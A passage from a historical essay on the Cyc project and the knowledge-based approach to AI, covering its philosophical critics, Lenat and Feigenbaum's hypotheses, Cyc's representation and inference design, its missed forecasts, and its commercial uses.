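The oldest of the arguments comes from Lewis Carroll's 1895 story *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*. The Tortoise accepts that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. It does not yet accept the conclusion that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks it to accept a third statement, that if the first two are true, the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise agrees but still doesn't draw the conclusion. It now wants a fourth statement, that if the first three are true, the conclusion must be true. However many statements Achilles adds, the Tortoise can ask for another.

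The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle used this story in *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1946). Knowing that something is so means having a fact or a rule, while knowing how to do something means being able to do it. A poor chess player can memorise every maxim that a strong player can put into words and still play badly, because he doesn't see when each maxim applies. Giving him another maxim about when to use the others only gives him one more thing to misapply. Put as an argument about machines:

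1. A stored rule produces a conclusion only if something applies it.
2. If applying a rule always required a further stored rule, the machine would have to apply that one too, and so on without end.
3. Therefore a machine that can reason must have some ability that is not a stored statement.

The reply is that the inference engine provides this ability. It applies rules because its code makes the computer do so, without consulting a statement that it should. The Tortoise is like a knowledge base with no engine. Carroll's regress does not refute the sufficiency claim, because that claim is about facts *plus* known methods of inference.

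The distinction still matters for Lenat and Feigenbaum's view that search strategies are just more knowledge. People can enter these strategies as advice, but the engine must already be able to find the right piece of advice and apply it at the right moment. If the engine does this badly, more advice may not help it, just as it doesn't help the poor chess player.

Adding facts can make an inference engine's search much longer. Suppose the engine finds ten rules it could apply at each step, and the answer is eight steps away. There are 10⁸, or 100 million, possible paths, and trying them all at a thousand paths a second takes about 28 hours. If people add so many facts that twenty rules apply at each step, there are 20⁸, or 25.6 billion, paths, and the search takes about 296 days. These figures are a worst case, because an engine that notices when two paths have led to the same statements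 can skip the repeats.

But suppose good advice narrows the engine's choice to two rules at each step. The search then has 2⁸ = 256 paths and takes about a quarter of a second. Adding facts can therefore make a program far slower if they open new paths, or far faster if they close old ones, as Dendral's chemical rules did. Most facts in a store of everyday knowledge will be irrelevant to any particular question, so the engine has to be good at ignoring them. Minsky had also warned, in a passage that Dreyfus quotes, that methods which work neatly on small models would not work efficiently on large ones.

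### How much each argument would rule out

Bar-Hillel wrote that "no existing or imaginable program" could work out the meaning of "pen" in his story, which, taken literally, rules out every program. Dreyfus sometimes went as far, arguing that a computer can deal only with separate elements and so can never be in a situation as a person is. A program that reliably understood such sentences in unfamiliar settings would refute Bar-Hillel, however it worked. It would also leave Dreyfus's claim with little practical force, though he could still deny that the program understood anything as people do.

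The regress of contexts, the answer to Minsky's count and Ryle's distinction are objections to representing knowledge as explicit facts. If they are right, no list of written statements captures what people know. Lenat's threshold claim is then as doubtful as the sufficiency claim, because it also begins with a list that people have written. A machine that learned from examples would not refute these objections, and its success might support them. Only a knowledge base that coped with new situations without anybody adding to it would be evidence against them.

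The frame problem and the amount of computation that search requires are objections to adding facts without improving inference. Carroll's regress is a more limited objection of this kind, since it shows only that some inference engine is necessary. People who accept all three can still believe that a machine needs an enormous store of facts and that humans can write it, as long as they accept that researchers do not yet have good enough methods for using it. Objections of this kind are the easiest to overcome. Reiter overcame a large part of the frame problem 22 years after McCarthy and Hayes described it, by finding a better way to write the rules.

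## 1976 to 1990: the case for Cyc and how it reasons

Douglas Lenat had written two programs that searched for discoveries. Each made some good ones and then stopped finding more. He concluded from these experiments that the programs had started with too little knowledge.

### Two programs that ran out of discoveries

AM (Automated Mathematician) was Lenat's doctoral project at Stanford in 1976. He started it with about 115 simple concepts, mostly from set theory, and about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb for guessing what is worth trying. The program kept a list of possible tasks, scored each for how promising it looked, and always did the one with the highest score. A task might be to find examples of a concept, or to loosen the definition of a concept that had hardly any examples. Finishing a task could add new concepts and tasks.

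One such heuristic is to look at the inputs for which a function gives an extreme result. For a function that lists a number's divisors, this leads to numbers with unusually few divisors, including the primes, which have exactly two. AM found the primes and Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. Mathematicians had known both for centuries. Lenat watched the program run and gave the concepts their usual names when he recognised them.

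After that, AM produced mostly dull variations. Lenat estimated that each interesting discovery relied on about 24 heuristics, and that each heuristic helped with about 24 discoveries. By those estimates, 250 heuristics could make 250 × 24 = 6,000 contributions, enough for 6,000 ÷ 24 = 250 discoveries. AM could not write new heuristics, so it made further progress only when Lenat added some.

Its successor, Eurisko, could change and combine its heuristics as well as its concepts. It became famous for playing Traveller, a science-fiction game in which players design fleets of spaceships on a fixed budget and then battle. In the 1981 tournament, most entrants had about 20 large ships. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, 75 of them slow and heavily armoured with many small weapons. It won, and a new Eurisko fleet won again in 1982 after the organisers had changed the rules. Lenat had reviewed the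 program's results every morning and deleted heuristics he thought were bad. He credited the first win 60 per cent to himself and 40 per cent to Eurisko.

Eurisko ran out of discoveries too, after several thousand hours of computer time in half a dozen fields. Lenat and Feigenbaum had expected computer time to be the limit, but they concluded that the program needed to start with a large share of what everyone knows about the world. They compared both programs to a campfire that dies because it is too small and too far from the nearest trees.

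The experiments have other possible explanations. In 1984 Lenat and John Seely Brown traced AM's success partly to Lisp, the programming language in which AM stored its concepts. A small change to a short Lisp program often gives another meaningful piece of mathematics, but a similar change to a heuristic usually gives nonsense. If they were right, how AM represented its knowledge mattered as well as how much it had. Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna complained in the same year that the published account of AM was too vague for anyone to rebuild the program. Lenat did not publish the code, so other researchers could not test whether AM would run longer with a few thousand everyday facts added.

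### Why expert systems stayed narrow

Lenat and Feigenbaum also drew evidence from expert systems. They reported that in many useful tasks, 50 to 1,000 if-then rules were enough to match a typical practitioner, and doubling that number brought a program most of the way to an expert's level. Each added rule brought a growing benefit until the program reached the practitioner's level, after which most new rules dealt with rare cases. By 1987 companies had built thousands of expert systems with very simple inference engines.

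Their builders kept them small by leaving things out. Suppose a program schedules the machines in a factory, and somebody drills a hole through the base plate of a milling machine. Most people would realise that the machine can still take large parts, though a small one might fall through the hole. The program can't work this out because it has no information about base plates, which scheduling didn't require.

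Connecting hundreds of expert systems did not solve the problem either. The builders of each program had interviewed experts and copied their shortcuts, including ways to avoid general reasoning about time. One program might record only the order of events, and another only how long each lasted. Lenat and Feigenbaum thought that joining such programs would require nearly all common knowledge, including general ideas of time, objects and people's beliefs.

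Language programs had a similar difficulty. Their builders could add whatever knowledge a sample text required, but the next page required more. The *Wall Street Journal*'s lead story on 7 April 1987 began by reporting that Texaco had "lost" a ruling in its legal "battle" with Pennzoil, and that the Supreme Court had "dismantled" Texaco's protection against posting a "crippling" bond. A reader who knows nothing about fights, machines or injuries will find these metaphors hard to follow.

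### What Lenat and Feigenbaum claimed

*On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, published in 1987 and in a longer version in 1991, turned these observations into a set of hypotheses. The first, the knowledge principle, holds that a program performs a complex task well mainly because of the knowledge it contains about that field, including facts, methods, models and heuristics. General problem-solving methods are too weak on their own because they leave too many possibilities to search. Dendral was the main example.

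According to the breadth hypothesis, a program facing a situation its builders did not foresee often has to fall back on more general knowledge or draw an analogy with specific knowledge from a distant field. In the first paper on Cyc, written in 1985, Lenat, Mayank Prakash and Mary Shepherd work through the analogy between medicine and war. Bacteria correspond to enemy soldiers, an infection to an invasion, and drugs to weapons. If the knowledge base has a rule about using infiltrators to weaken an enemy from within, but nothing similar under medicine, the program could propose a medical rule by exchanging the terms, and a person would then check it.

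The same paper also gives an example of a worthless analogy, that juries have twelve members and doughnuts are sold by the dozen. Lenat and Feigenbaum say that analogies are useful when similar causes produce the similarity, as they often do in the real world. This helps to explain why the method works, but a program still has to find the good analogies among millions of bad ones. They postponed this problem until programs were finding distant analogies through long searches. Researchers could then ask what extra knowledge lets people skip most of the search, and enter that too. Bar-Hillel had asked McCarthy almost the same question in 1958, and Lenat and Feigenbaum's answer works only if what programs lack is more knowledge.

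Their third important hypothesis is the "Knowledge Is All There Is" claim from the start of this history, that intelligence doesn't need a sophisticated control structure that researchers have yet to discover. They imagined a program that picks a strategy, applies it for a while, monitors its progress and switches strategies when some other piece of knowledge suggests a change.

Lenat and Feigenbaum also rated their evidence, calling it overwhelming for the knowledge principle and strong for breadth. They saw only a moderate basis for their research plan, and only "suggestive" evidence that anyone could carry it out before 2000. The evidence they called overwhelming came from specialised programs, and they had much less evidence for the claims that mattered for general intelligence.

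They rejected several alternatives, and the hopes they dismissed as wishful included "If only our neural net were big enough". They argued that running many processors in parallel divides the time for a task by a fixed number, while knowledge can reduce how fast the time grows as the task gets harder. In the earlier example of an eight-step search, a thousand processors would cut the time from 296 days to about seven hours, while good advice cut it to a quarter of a second. The comparison is fair for a search through rules, but it doesn't show that a large neural network cannot learn the advice from examples.

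### A million concepts in three stages

Lenat and Feigenbaum's plan had three stages: hand entry, reading and discovery. They drew a curve for each to show how its speed changes as the knowledge base grows. Hand entry stays at roughly the same speed, though it might slow down because related entries take longer to find, or speed up because a person can copy a similar entry and edit it. Reading is almost useless at first and gets faster as the program understands more. Both drop to zero at the limit of human knowledge, where nobody can supply the next fact and the program can only learn more through discovery.

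An obvious objection to entering facts by hand is that children learn a great deal without it. Lenat and Feigenbaum replied that evolution has prepared a newborn's brain to learn many simple facts about the world, and that the senses supply it with edges, shapes and movements rather than raw light. The reply is reasonable, but it weakens their case for hand entry. If a child starts with a brain well arranged for learning, rather than with a list of statements, a machine might need a similar arrangement more than it needs the list.

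For the first stage, they estimated that a knowledge base of under a million frames would give a significant improvement. A frame is a record about one concept, with a labelled slot for each kind of information, such as an animal's habitat or body parts. They expected the work to take about 200 person-years, $50 million and a decade. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is 400,000 hours, so completing a million frames would require each person to finish two and a half an hour.

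They also said that a million was about all that people know. They gave three estimates in 1987, and the 1991 version added a fourth, based on the brain.

| Starting point | Calculation | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| A one-volume-sized encyclopedia (Cyc) | 30,000 articles × 30 frames each | 900,000 |
| Vocabulary (a Japanese electronic dictionary project) | 200,000 words × "a few" languages, here five | 1,000,000 |
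| Memory (Minsky) | 200,000 hours from birth to 21 × 4 new entries an hour | 800,000 |
| Brain cells (1991) | A trillion cells, one for each link between two concepts, so √1,000,000,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

The agreement is less impressive than it looks because every line includes a number that somebody guessed. Minsky's method gives eight million entries if a person forms forty new memories an hour. His 200,000 hours include sleep, and counting only sixteen waking hours a day for 21 years, at his own rate, gives about 490,000. The dictionary estimate counts the same concept more than once if the English and Japanese words for water each get a frame. The last line assumes that one brain cell stores one link, which nobody had shown. Lenat and Feigenbaum knew that counting the connections between brain cells, or the details in mental images, gave much larger totals. They set those totals aside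 because nobody knew how the brain stores memories, but the estimate from brain cells has the same problem.

They thought 20 to 50 per cent of the million concepts, or 200,000 to 500,000, would be enough. If a speaker picks a comparison at random from everything people know, a program that knows 30 per cent of it will recognise the comparison 30 per cent of the time. They admitted that the useful comparisons might be concentrated in a smaller part of that knowledge, and that they could find out only by building the knowledge base. But they had stated the project's size, cost and duration beforehand, so others could check the plan.

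A million concepts is also a much bigger target than a million assertions, because a million frames with ten filled slots each hold ten million statements. By 1995 Lenat was counting about 100,000 concepts and a million assertions, and he measured critical mass in assertions.

### How people told things to Cyc

Lenat's team began Cyc in 1984 at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation in Austin, Texas, a research company founded jointly by American computer firms. The name comes from "encyclopedia". The team went through encyclopedia articles sentence by sentence, but mostly entered what the writer had assumed readers already knew. For example, if a furnace uses up coke to turn ore into metal, the coke and the ore must both be worth less than the metal. The team then looked for the most general form of each assumption, in this case that the products of a commercial process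 are worth more than its inputs. They also asked what happened between one sentence and the next, and which questions anyone who had read the article should be able to answer. From reading that Napoleon died on St Helena and that Wellington was saddened, a program should be able to infer that Wellington outlived Napoleon.

Even a short sentence could be hard to enter. "Grebes have small wings" might compare a grebe's wings with any of these:

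- a metre rule
- the wings one would expect on a water bird
- the wings one would expect from the size of a grebe's other parts
- the wings of most water birds
- the average size of a grebe's own parts
- the proportion of wing to body in a typical water bird

The 1985 paper takes the last of the six meanings as the intended one and gives each meaning its own kind of slot. A grebe could have longer wings than a sparrow and still have small wings in the intended sense. A person entering the fact has to notice that there is a choice of meanings, and a program that learned by reading would have to make that choice without help.

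Frames worked badly for some other statements. "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio" relates three places, but a slot in Austin's frame naturally links Austin to only one other thing. "Israel believes the U.S. wanted Arafat to receive the Nobel Peace Prize" puts a wish inside a belief. The team therefore moved to CycL, a language based on predicate calculus, the standard logic for statements that use "all" and "some", with additions for statements about other statements.

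A statement in CycL gives the relation first, then the things it relates. *(isa Felix Cat)* means that Felix is a cat, and *(genls Cat Animal)* means that every cat is an animal. (Real CycL also puts a marker before each name.) Northwestern University's *A Brief Introduction to the OpenCyc Ontology*, a guide to a part of Cyc that Lenat's company later made public, explains that people have to enter the fact that animals need to eat and sleep only once, under Animal, for it to hold for cats and any new kind of animal. The *genls* links between categories allow no exceptions, so exceptions have to go into rules.

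### Birds that don't fly and worlds with vampires

Most rules in Cyc are true by default, meaning that the engine relies on them unless it has a reason not to. Suppose the knowledge base has these four assertions:

1. Birds can fly (by default).
2. Penguins cannot fly (by default).
3. Every penguin is a bird.
4. Pingu is a bird.

The engine concludes from 1 and 4 that Pingu can fly. If somebody then adds that Pingu is a penguin, 2 gives it an argument that he cannot. The engine compares the two arguments, and an assertion that the narrower category usually takes precedence would lead it to favour the penguin rule. Unlike in ordinary logic, a new statement can remove an earlier conclusion, so the engine must be able to withdraw the conclusion that Pingu can fly and anything it derived from it.

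At first the team gave each assertion a number for how certain it was. Lenat says they stopped because nobody knew whether the chance of seeing a person's nose but not their heart was 0.99982 or something slightly different, and people adjusted the last decimal places to make one rule override another. This became unmanageable with dozens of people inventing numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules. The team then dropped the numbers and treated assertions as true by default, adding assertions that one statement is less likely than another where needed.

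This avoids false precision but leaves out some useful information. A conclusion that depends on a long chain of uncertain rules is much less reliable than one that depends on a single rule, but if the engine records every conclusion as true by default, both have the same status. People have to write further rules to make the engine give less weight to long chains.

Cyc uses contexts because people believe incompatible things and most statements depend on unstated conditions. Vampires exist in some stories but not in zoology, and "You can usually see people's noses" assumes that there is light. Cyc keeps each assertion in one or more contexts, each with its own assumptions. The engine can move an assertion to another context only if it brings along the assumptions that the two contexts don't share. If it tries to move the statement about noses to a context of total darkness, it must also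 bring the assumption of light, which is false there, so the statement doesn't apply.

Without such separation, a single contradiction would let ordinary logic prove any statement. Suppose the store contains both "vampires exist" and "vampires do not exist". From the first, it follows that either vampires exist or the moon is cheese. The second rules out the first half, so the moon is cheese. Lenat and Feigenbaum therefore gave up on making a large knowledge base consistent as a whole and asked only for consistency within each part. They pointed out that physics had made progress for decades with both a wave model and a particle model of light.

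The team also treated events as objects, following the philosopher Donald Davidson. Somebody could enter "John gave Mary a book" as *(gave John Mary Book1)*, with three places after the verb. There would then be no place for the fact that it happened in August, or in a library, and adding places would mean changing every rule about giving. If the event itself has a name, people can add as many details as they like:

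- *(isa Event1 Giving)*
- *(giver Event1 John)*
- *(receiver Event1 Mary)*
- *(given Event1 Book1)*
- *(month Event1 August)*
- *(place Event1 Library)*

A rule for inferring that the receiver has the object afterwards needs only the first, third and fourth lines, so it works even if the month is unknown. The drawback is that one short sentence becomes six assertions.

### Many inference engines instead of one

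A language that can express beliefs, exceptions and statements about other statements is convenient for entering knowledge, but reasoning in it is slow. No program can derive every valid conclusion in full higher-order logic, where rules can refer to any property or relation. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, write that most reasoning programs settle for a fast logic that can express much less. They claim that Cyc overcame this trade-off and could reason in higher-order logic in real time.

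Cyc keeps the same knowledge in two forms. People write it in CycL, and the system translates this into representations suited to particular kinds of reasoning, each with its own inference engine. Cyc had two engines in 1986, about twenty by 1990 and eventually more than 1,100. The engines post partial results in a shared workspace, called a blackboard, and any engine that can use a result continues from it.

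To work out whether Felix the cat could be a moose, a general engine might try rules about hunting, milk and Canada. An engine that handles only categories goes up through the groups that cats belong to, does the same for moose, and checks whether the two categories can overlap. This takes a few dozen steps, even if the knowledge base has ten million assertions about other things. By 2007 the developers had found that Cyc answered questions faster with its most general engine switched off, and in 2010 they turned that engine off for good.

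Cyc did not entirely overcome the trade-off. Lenat wrote in 1995 that the team had given up completeness, so Cyc may miss conclusions that follow from its stored assertions. This is a sensible compromise, since people miss conclusions too, but it makes it harder to tell whether a failure comes from a missing fact or a missing inference engine.

The growing number of engines also counts against the "Knowledge Is All There Is" hypothesis. When Cyc was too slow at some kind of problem, programmers had to write a new engine and could not simply enter another assertion. Lenat and Feigenbaum had defined intelligence as the power to find an adequate solution *rapidly* in an immense space of possibilities, so speed was part of what the facts were supposed to provide. This weakens a defense that Cyc's supporters could offer, that each engine uses a familiar method and only speeds up what a general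 engine could do eventually.

### No mouse is a moose

The number of assertions in a knowledge base is a poor measure of how much knowledge it contains. For example, one way to tell a program that 10,000 kinds of organism are all different is to enter a statement for every pair, such as "no mouse is a moose" and "no mouse is an oak". That takes 10,000 × 9,999 ÷ 2 = 49,995,000 statements.

The other way is to enter 10,000 statements that each put one kind in its larger group, such as "mice are rodents", and one rule that two groups have no members in common if neither is known to include the other. Neither mice nor moose are known to include the other, so no mouse is a moose. These 10,001 assertions let the program answer every question that the 50 million would answer. Adding a newly discovered beetle takes one statement instead of 10,000.

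Rules save even more statements when the facts are about individuals. In a hypothetical example from Encyclopedia.pub, Cyc's knowledge base includes a billion people and animals. Stating separately that each is different from every other, such as that Mickey Mouse is not Abraham Lincoln, would take about 10¹⁸ statements, counting each pair in both directions. Once Cyc records what kind of thing each individual is, the rule about groups covers nearly all of these pairs. It cannot show that Abraham Lincoln is not Jennifer Lopez, since both are human, so Cyc needs one more rule, that individuals with different names are different unless someone says otherwise.

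A general rule can turn a missing fact into a false conclusion. If nobody has entered that moose are mammals, the rule about groups implies that no moose is a mammal, and the engine may then use that falsehood in other arguments. With the longer list, the same omission would only have left the question unanswered.

Lenat used a similar example about jobs to argue that the exact number of assertions is a "red herring". Cyc had about a thousand occupations, with a thousand rules such as "surgeons are doctors" and one general rule that occupations usually don't overlap. Adding another million rules such as "surgeons are rarely masons" would have added no knowledge. His team wanted to build Cyc quickly, so it preferred fewer assertions but didn't worry about some repetition.

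He was right, but his argument also applies to the forecasts that used such counts. Minsky's hundred thousand elements and Lenat's million axioms specify an amount of work, but how much that work covers depends on how general the entries are. A better measure is how many new questions the program can answer in a reasonable time, provided that people other than its builders choose the questions.

### McDermott's doubts about logic

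Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, had spent years trying to put everyday knowledge into logic. In *A Critique of Pure Reason* (1987) he explained why he no longer expected this to work. His main target was a proposal by Patrick Hayes, who had described the frame problem with McCarthy, to write down most of commonsense knowledge in logic before writing the programs that would use it. McDermott's argument was roughly this:

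1. Researchers can judge a set of statements without a program only if they can see what ought to follow from it.
2. Logic tells them this only if most everyday reasoning is deduction, or close to it.
3. Much everyday reasoning is not deduction. A mechanic who hears a rattle and suspects the exhaust is choosing a likely explanation, and the known facts do not prove it.
4. Therefore people cannot write down the knowledge first and leave the program for later.

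McDermott had also studied, with Steve Hanks, an example of how default rules could go wrong. Someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a man called Fred. By default, loaded guns stay loaded and living people stay alive, but firing a loaded gun at Fred kills him. People conclude that Fred dies. The formal systems of the time also allowed a second story, in which the gun somehow became unloaded during the wait and Fred survived. Each story breaks one default, and those systems gave no reason to choose the first over the second.

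Lenat and Feigenbaum agreed with much of this. They too mocked the hope that researchers could "axiomatize the world, and deduce everything", and they thought early attempts at mathematical neatness wasted time. Cyc weighed arguments for and against a conclusion instead of relying only on proof. For a case like Fred's, people could add an assertion about which argument to prefer, though someone would have to foresee that kind of case.

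The last step of McDermott's argument is harder for Lenat and Feigenbaum to answer. Cyc had a working program from the beginning, but most of its future uses were unknown when people entered the knowledge. Lenat and Feigenbaum planned to proceed by trial and error, changing the language when something proved awkward to express and the engine when an operation proved slow. The move from frames to predicate calculus shows that they followed this plan. It also supports McDermott's argument, because the team had to rewrite knowledge that it had entered before finding out how the program needed to use it.

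### Smith's doubts about the encyclopedia

Brian Cantwell Smith, a computer scientist and philosopher at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, reviewed the longer version of Lenat and Feigenbaum's paper in *The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia* (1991). He complained that they went straight from broad intuitions about knowledge to a detailed engineering project, skipping the questions of what it is for a machine to represent something and how a statement gets its meaning.

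One of Dreyfus's objections was that meaning depends on the situation. "The meeting starts in an hour" is true at one time and false at another, and to act on it, a listener has to know what time it is now. A store of general statements does not supply this. Lenat's contexts are a partial answer. In 1995 he described short-lived contexts for a single point in a conversation, in which words such as "now" and "he" have a definite meaning. Once the program has the right context, it can work out when to leave for the meeting, but it must first establish which context it is in, which is close to Dreyfus's problem of recognising the situation.

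Smith also argued that an intelligent system has to take part in the world. An encyclopedia's article on owls is about owls because the people who wrote it and read it can see and recognise owls. The encyclopedia does not understand it. If Cyc is similar, its symbols have meaning only to its users, and a million more assertions would not change that.

Lenat did not accept that a machine needs a body to give its symbols meaning. He and Feigenbaum relied on Newell and Simon's hypothesis that a digital computer working on structures of symbols has sufficient means for intelligent action, though they called it "an article of faith".

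How much Smith's objection matters depends on what the machine is for. A program could give good advice about owls to people who can see them, even if its symbols have meaning only for those people. In the third stage of Lenat and Feigenbaum's plan, the machine learns by experiment, so it would need a way to observe the results, either through its own instruments or through people's reports.

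## 1985 to 2023: what was forecast for Cyc and what it achieved

Cyc began with an unusually checkable plan. In 1985 Lenat and two colleagues listed eight targets, and for each they said how they would measure progress and what they would do if they missed it. One target was to represent a sample article of each of the roughly 400 kinds they had found in an encyclopedia. They expected this to take about 10,000 frames. If they still could not do it after a few years, they wrote, it would be time to rethink the entire project.

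A later target was to enter a whole one-volume desk encyclopedia of about 30,000 articles. Most were one paragraph long, and the team assumed that a lightly trained person could enter one paragraph a day. At 200 working days a year, entering the encyclopedia would take 150 person-years. The *Encyclopædia Britannica* had nine times as many articles, each about five times as long, so at the same pace it would have taken 6,750 person-years.

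The team also proposed a good test of whether commonsense knowledge has a manageable limit. In autumn 1985 each new article required dozens of new commonsense frames. They guessed that after the first few thousand articles this would fall to about one new frame for every ten articles. A published record of that rate would have helped settle the argument between Minsky and his critics about whether anyone could write down everyday knowledge. Lenat's 1995 article gives totals, from which readers can't tell whether the rate fell.

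### Ten years away, three times

These are the main dated forecasts for Cyc. The 1985 and 1995 forecasts come from Lenat's own articles. The others come from later summaries of press interviews and of a 1989 text, so their exact wording is less certain.

| Made | Forecast | Due | Horizon in years | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Encode about 30,000 encyclopedia articles | About 1995 | 10 | Dropped; the team turned to what articles leave unsaid |
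| 1989 | Nobody would think of having a computer without Cyc | About 2000 | 11 | Missed |
| 1991 | Reach the breakeven point, at about ten million facts | 1994 or 1995 | 3 to 4 | Missed |
| 1995 | "Very high" hopes for language understanding and machine learning | 2005 | 10 | Not fulfilled, but too vague to score |
| 1997–98 | A "generally intelligent artifact" | 2020 or 2025 | 22 to 28 | Missed by Cyc |
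| 2001 | 100 million assertions, about what a typical person knows | 2007 | 6 | Missed; about 15 million in 2016 |
| 2001 | Learn everything humanity knows by reading and talking to people | 2011 | 10 | Missed |

Some accounts give 1993 as the deadline for the encyclopedia. The table has 1995 because the 1985 paper gives "roughly one decade" for that target.

The forecasts about reading show most clearly how the expected dates moved back. When the project started, Lenat expected Cyc to begin collecting knowledge by reading in the mid-1990s. In November 1995 he wrote that Cyc was still "moving toward the transition point", and he hoped it would get there in the next ten years. In 2001, sixteen years after the first plan, he drew a graph for the journalist Clive Thompson. The curve rose slowly until 2000, while staff entered facts by hand, then climbed steeply and began to flatten about ten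 years later, when Cyc would have read everything there was to read.

The steep part of the 2001 curve depended on contributions from the public. *Birth of a Thinking Machine* (Hiltzik, 2001) reported that Cycorp, the company that had taken over the project in 1995, was about to release OpenCyc, a free portion containing about a twentieth of the full knowledge base. Users would be able to propose new facts, which a technical board would review. Lenat hoped that volunteers would enter ten million assertions in 2002. In 2005 Cycorp also put a game online in which players judged whether statements were true, false or senseless. Far fewer volunteers took part than Lenat needed. Cycorp withdrew OpenCyc in 2017, explaining that people had been confusing it with Cyc.

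Lenat had become more cautious by 2005. In an interview that year, he said it could easily take another two decades before countless other programs relied on a much larger Cyc.

### From one million assertions to thirty million

The final totals in the next table come from Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025). The 2016 figure comes from *One Genius’ Lonely Crusade to Teach a Computer Common Sense* (2016), which calls the entries "rules" and gives the example that people hold a coffee cup with the open end up.

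| Date | Assertions | Person-years | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | About 1 million | About 100 | Not given |
| 2001 | 1.4 million | About 500 | $50 million |
| 2016 | 15 million | Not given | Not given |
| Final count | About 30 million | 2,000 | $200 million |

Lenat and Feigenbaum had allowed $50 million and 200 person-years for entering knowledge by hand. By 2001 the project had spent the $50 million and used 500 person-years. In the end it took $200 million and 2,000 person-years.

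If Cyc had been getting better at reading, each person-year should have added more assertions as the knowledge base grew. The average was about 10,000 assertions per person-year up to 1995, fell to about 1,000 between 1995 and 2001 (400,000 assertions in 400 person-years), and rose to about 19,000 after 2001. The last figure looks like progress towards breakeven, and Cyc's software may well have helped people work faster.

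But the average also depends on what people were entering. Cyc's staff estimated that a single general rule took about 80 minutes, including the time to question people and test the result. For a terrorism database that Cycorp ran from 2004 to 2008, a lightly trained specialist could fill in forms and add up to 100 specific assertions an hour, such as the year a group was founded. The total therefore rises quickly when a project moves from general rules to specific facts. The person-years also include programming and work for customers, which may explain part of the dip before 2001.

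### What outsiders saw

Vaughan Pratt, a Stanford computer scientist who thought machines needed better reasoning rather than more facts, tried Cyc for two and a half hours with one of its engineers present. Hiltzik dates the visit to 1984, the year the project began, but Pratt wrote his own account in 1994. Pratt was impressed when Cyc found inconsistencies between databases. He then asked his own questions, including "Can people run?" and "How big is the Earth?", and the program seemed to get stuck searching its knowledge base.

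Pratt said that "Cyc didn't know what it knew", and he thought it had no mechanism for finding a specific fact. Bar-Hillel had raised much the same difficulty with McCarthy in 1958. Cycorp's programmers later told Pratt that they had fixed the flaw. One short visit can't show how Cyc would have done on a large set of questions, but it is better evidence than a demonstration because Pratt chose the questions and Cyc's builders did not know them in advance.

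Lenat knew that finding the right facts was a problem. Wolfram (2023) recalls in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World with Logic* that Lenat at first saw the search for correct inferences as the main difficulty.

By Cycorp's account, Cyc did much better in a Pentagon trial in July 1998. About a dozen teams each received 300 pages of obscure data to put into their systems, and examiners then asked complicated strategic questions. Cycorp said that Cyc scored more than all the other systems combined, and the Pentagon made it the core of a new research programme. The result counts in Cyc's favour, but a team could also do well by being good at encoding the 300 pages, whether or not its program contained much other knowledge.

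Project Halo allows a fairer comparison. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, wanted a "Digital Aristotle", a program that could answer questions about science and explain its answers. In the pilot, three teams, one of them from Cycorp, each encoded the same 70 pages of an advanced chemistry course for American school students. The programs then had to answer exam questions that the teams had not seen and justify their answers. Noah Friedland and colleagues reported in 2004 that all three performed at about the level of the median human candidate.

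That was a real achievement for a machine working from logical statements. But it only weakly supports Lenat's theory, because the two teams without Cyc's store of everyday facts reached a similar level. Such chemistry problems depend mostly on definitions, equations and arithmetic that a textbook states, so commonsense knowledge may have given Cycorp little advantage. The work was also expensive. Allen paid Cycorp about $700,000, or $10,000 for each page of the course.

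### What customers used Cyc for

The best-documented application was at the Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital group, which worked with Cycorp from 2007 on a system for finding patients for heart research. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years’ Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) gives one request as "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window" (an operation to drain fluid from around the heart). The system handled such a request in four steps:

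1. The doctor typed the request in English.
2. Cyc looked for words and phrases it recognised and offered several fragments of a formal query.
3. The doctor clicked on the fragments that matched what he or she meant, and Cyc joined them together.
4. Cyc searched the hospital's records and gave the matching patients, with the chain of reasoning behind each match.

Lenat said in 2019 that the project had required 120,000 new assertions, about half of one per cent of the knowledge base. About 95 per cent of the assertions that Cyc used to answer the queries were already in the knowledge base. These figures are the most direct evidence that entering general knowledge once can save work later, as the threshold claim requires. A stronger test would have been to give the same task to a team that started with an ordinary medical database, and compare how long each team took.

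In step 3, though, the doctor did the hardest part, which was to understand the request and choose its formal version. The terrorism database worked the same way. MathCraft, a game in which children learned arithmetic by correcting a computer character's mistakes, only let them choose from options Cyc had already produced.

Banks also used Cyc. Goldman Sachs monitored its computer systems with it, and another project used it to search for insider trading. In one case Cyc inferred from an organisation chart that two people knew each other, because they had sat next to each other several years earlier. A conventional program could apply the same rule if its builders had thought to include it. Cyc may have had an advantage because somebody had already entered the rule for another reason.

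It is hard to tell how often this happened. Former employees have written online that programmers sometimes hand-coded the steps to an answer that Lenat believed Cyc had worked out from general principles. The accounts are anonymous and unverified, but they illustrate why any knowledge base is hard to judge by its output. A customer who sees a correct answer cannot tell whether it came from twenty old assertions about people or from one that a programmer had just added.

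In 2015 the computer scientist Ernest Davis and the psychologist Gary Marcus, who both favour using explicit knowledge in AI, wrote that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc contained and could do. They could not tell how much of Cyc dealt with common sense and how much with specialities such as medical records, and they had seen very few specific examples of its commonsense reasoning. They added that several organisations had evaluated Cyc privately but had not published the results.

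Cycorp's own list of its papers includes at least five from 2006, on subjects such as working out which sense of a word a writer intends. Most of the company's papers described ways to get knowledge into Cyc, and researchers had much less information about how well it reasoned with that knowledge. Around 2016, the company also took most of its technical documentation off the public web.

Cycorp did succeed as a business, staying profitable for most of its history with a staff of 50 to 200. At a 2018 meeting of people who had built the first expert systems, a speaker from Cycorp said it was in effect an expert-systems company, and the last large one left.

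### Why Cyc did not learn to read

By about 2001 Cyc could turn most CycL into stiff but understandable English, using grammar rules and English words for each concept that people had entered. Turning English into CycL was much harder because an English sentence leaves out a great deal that a CycL statement has to include.

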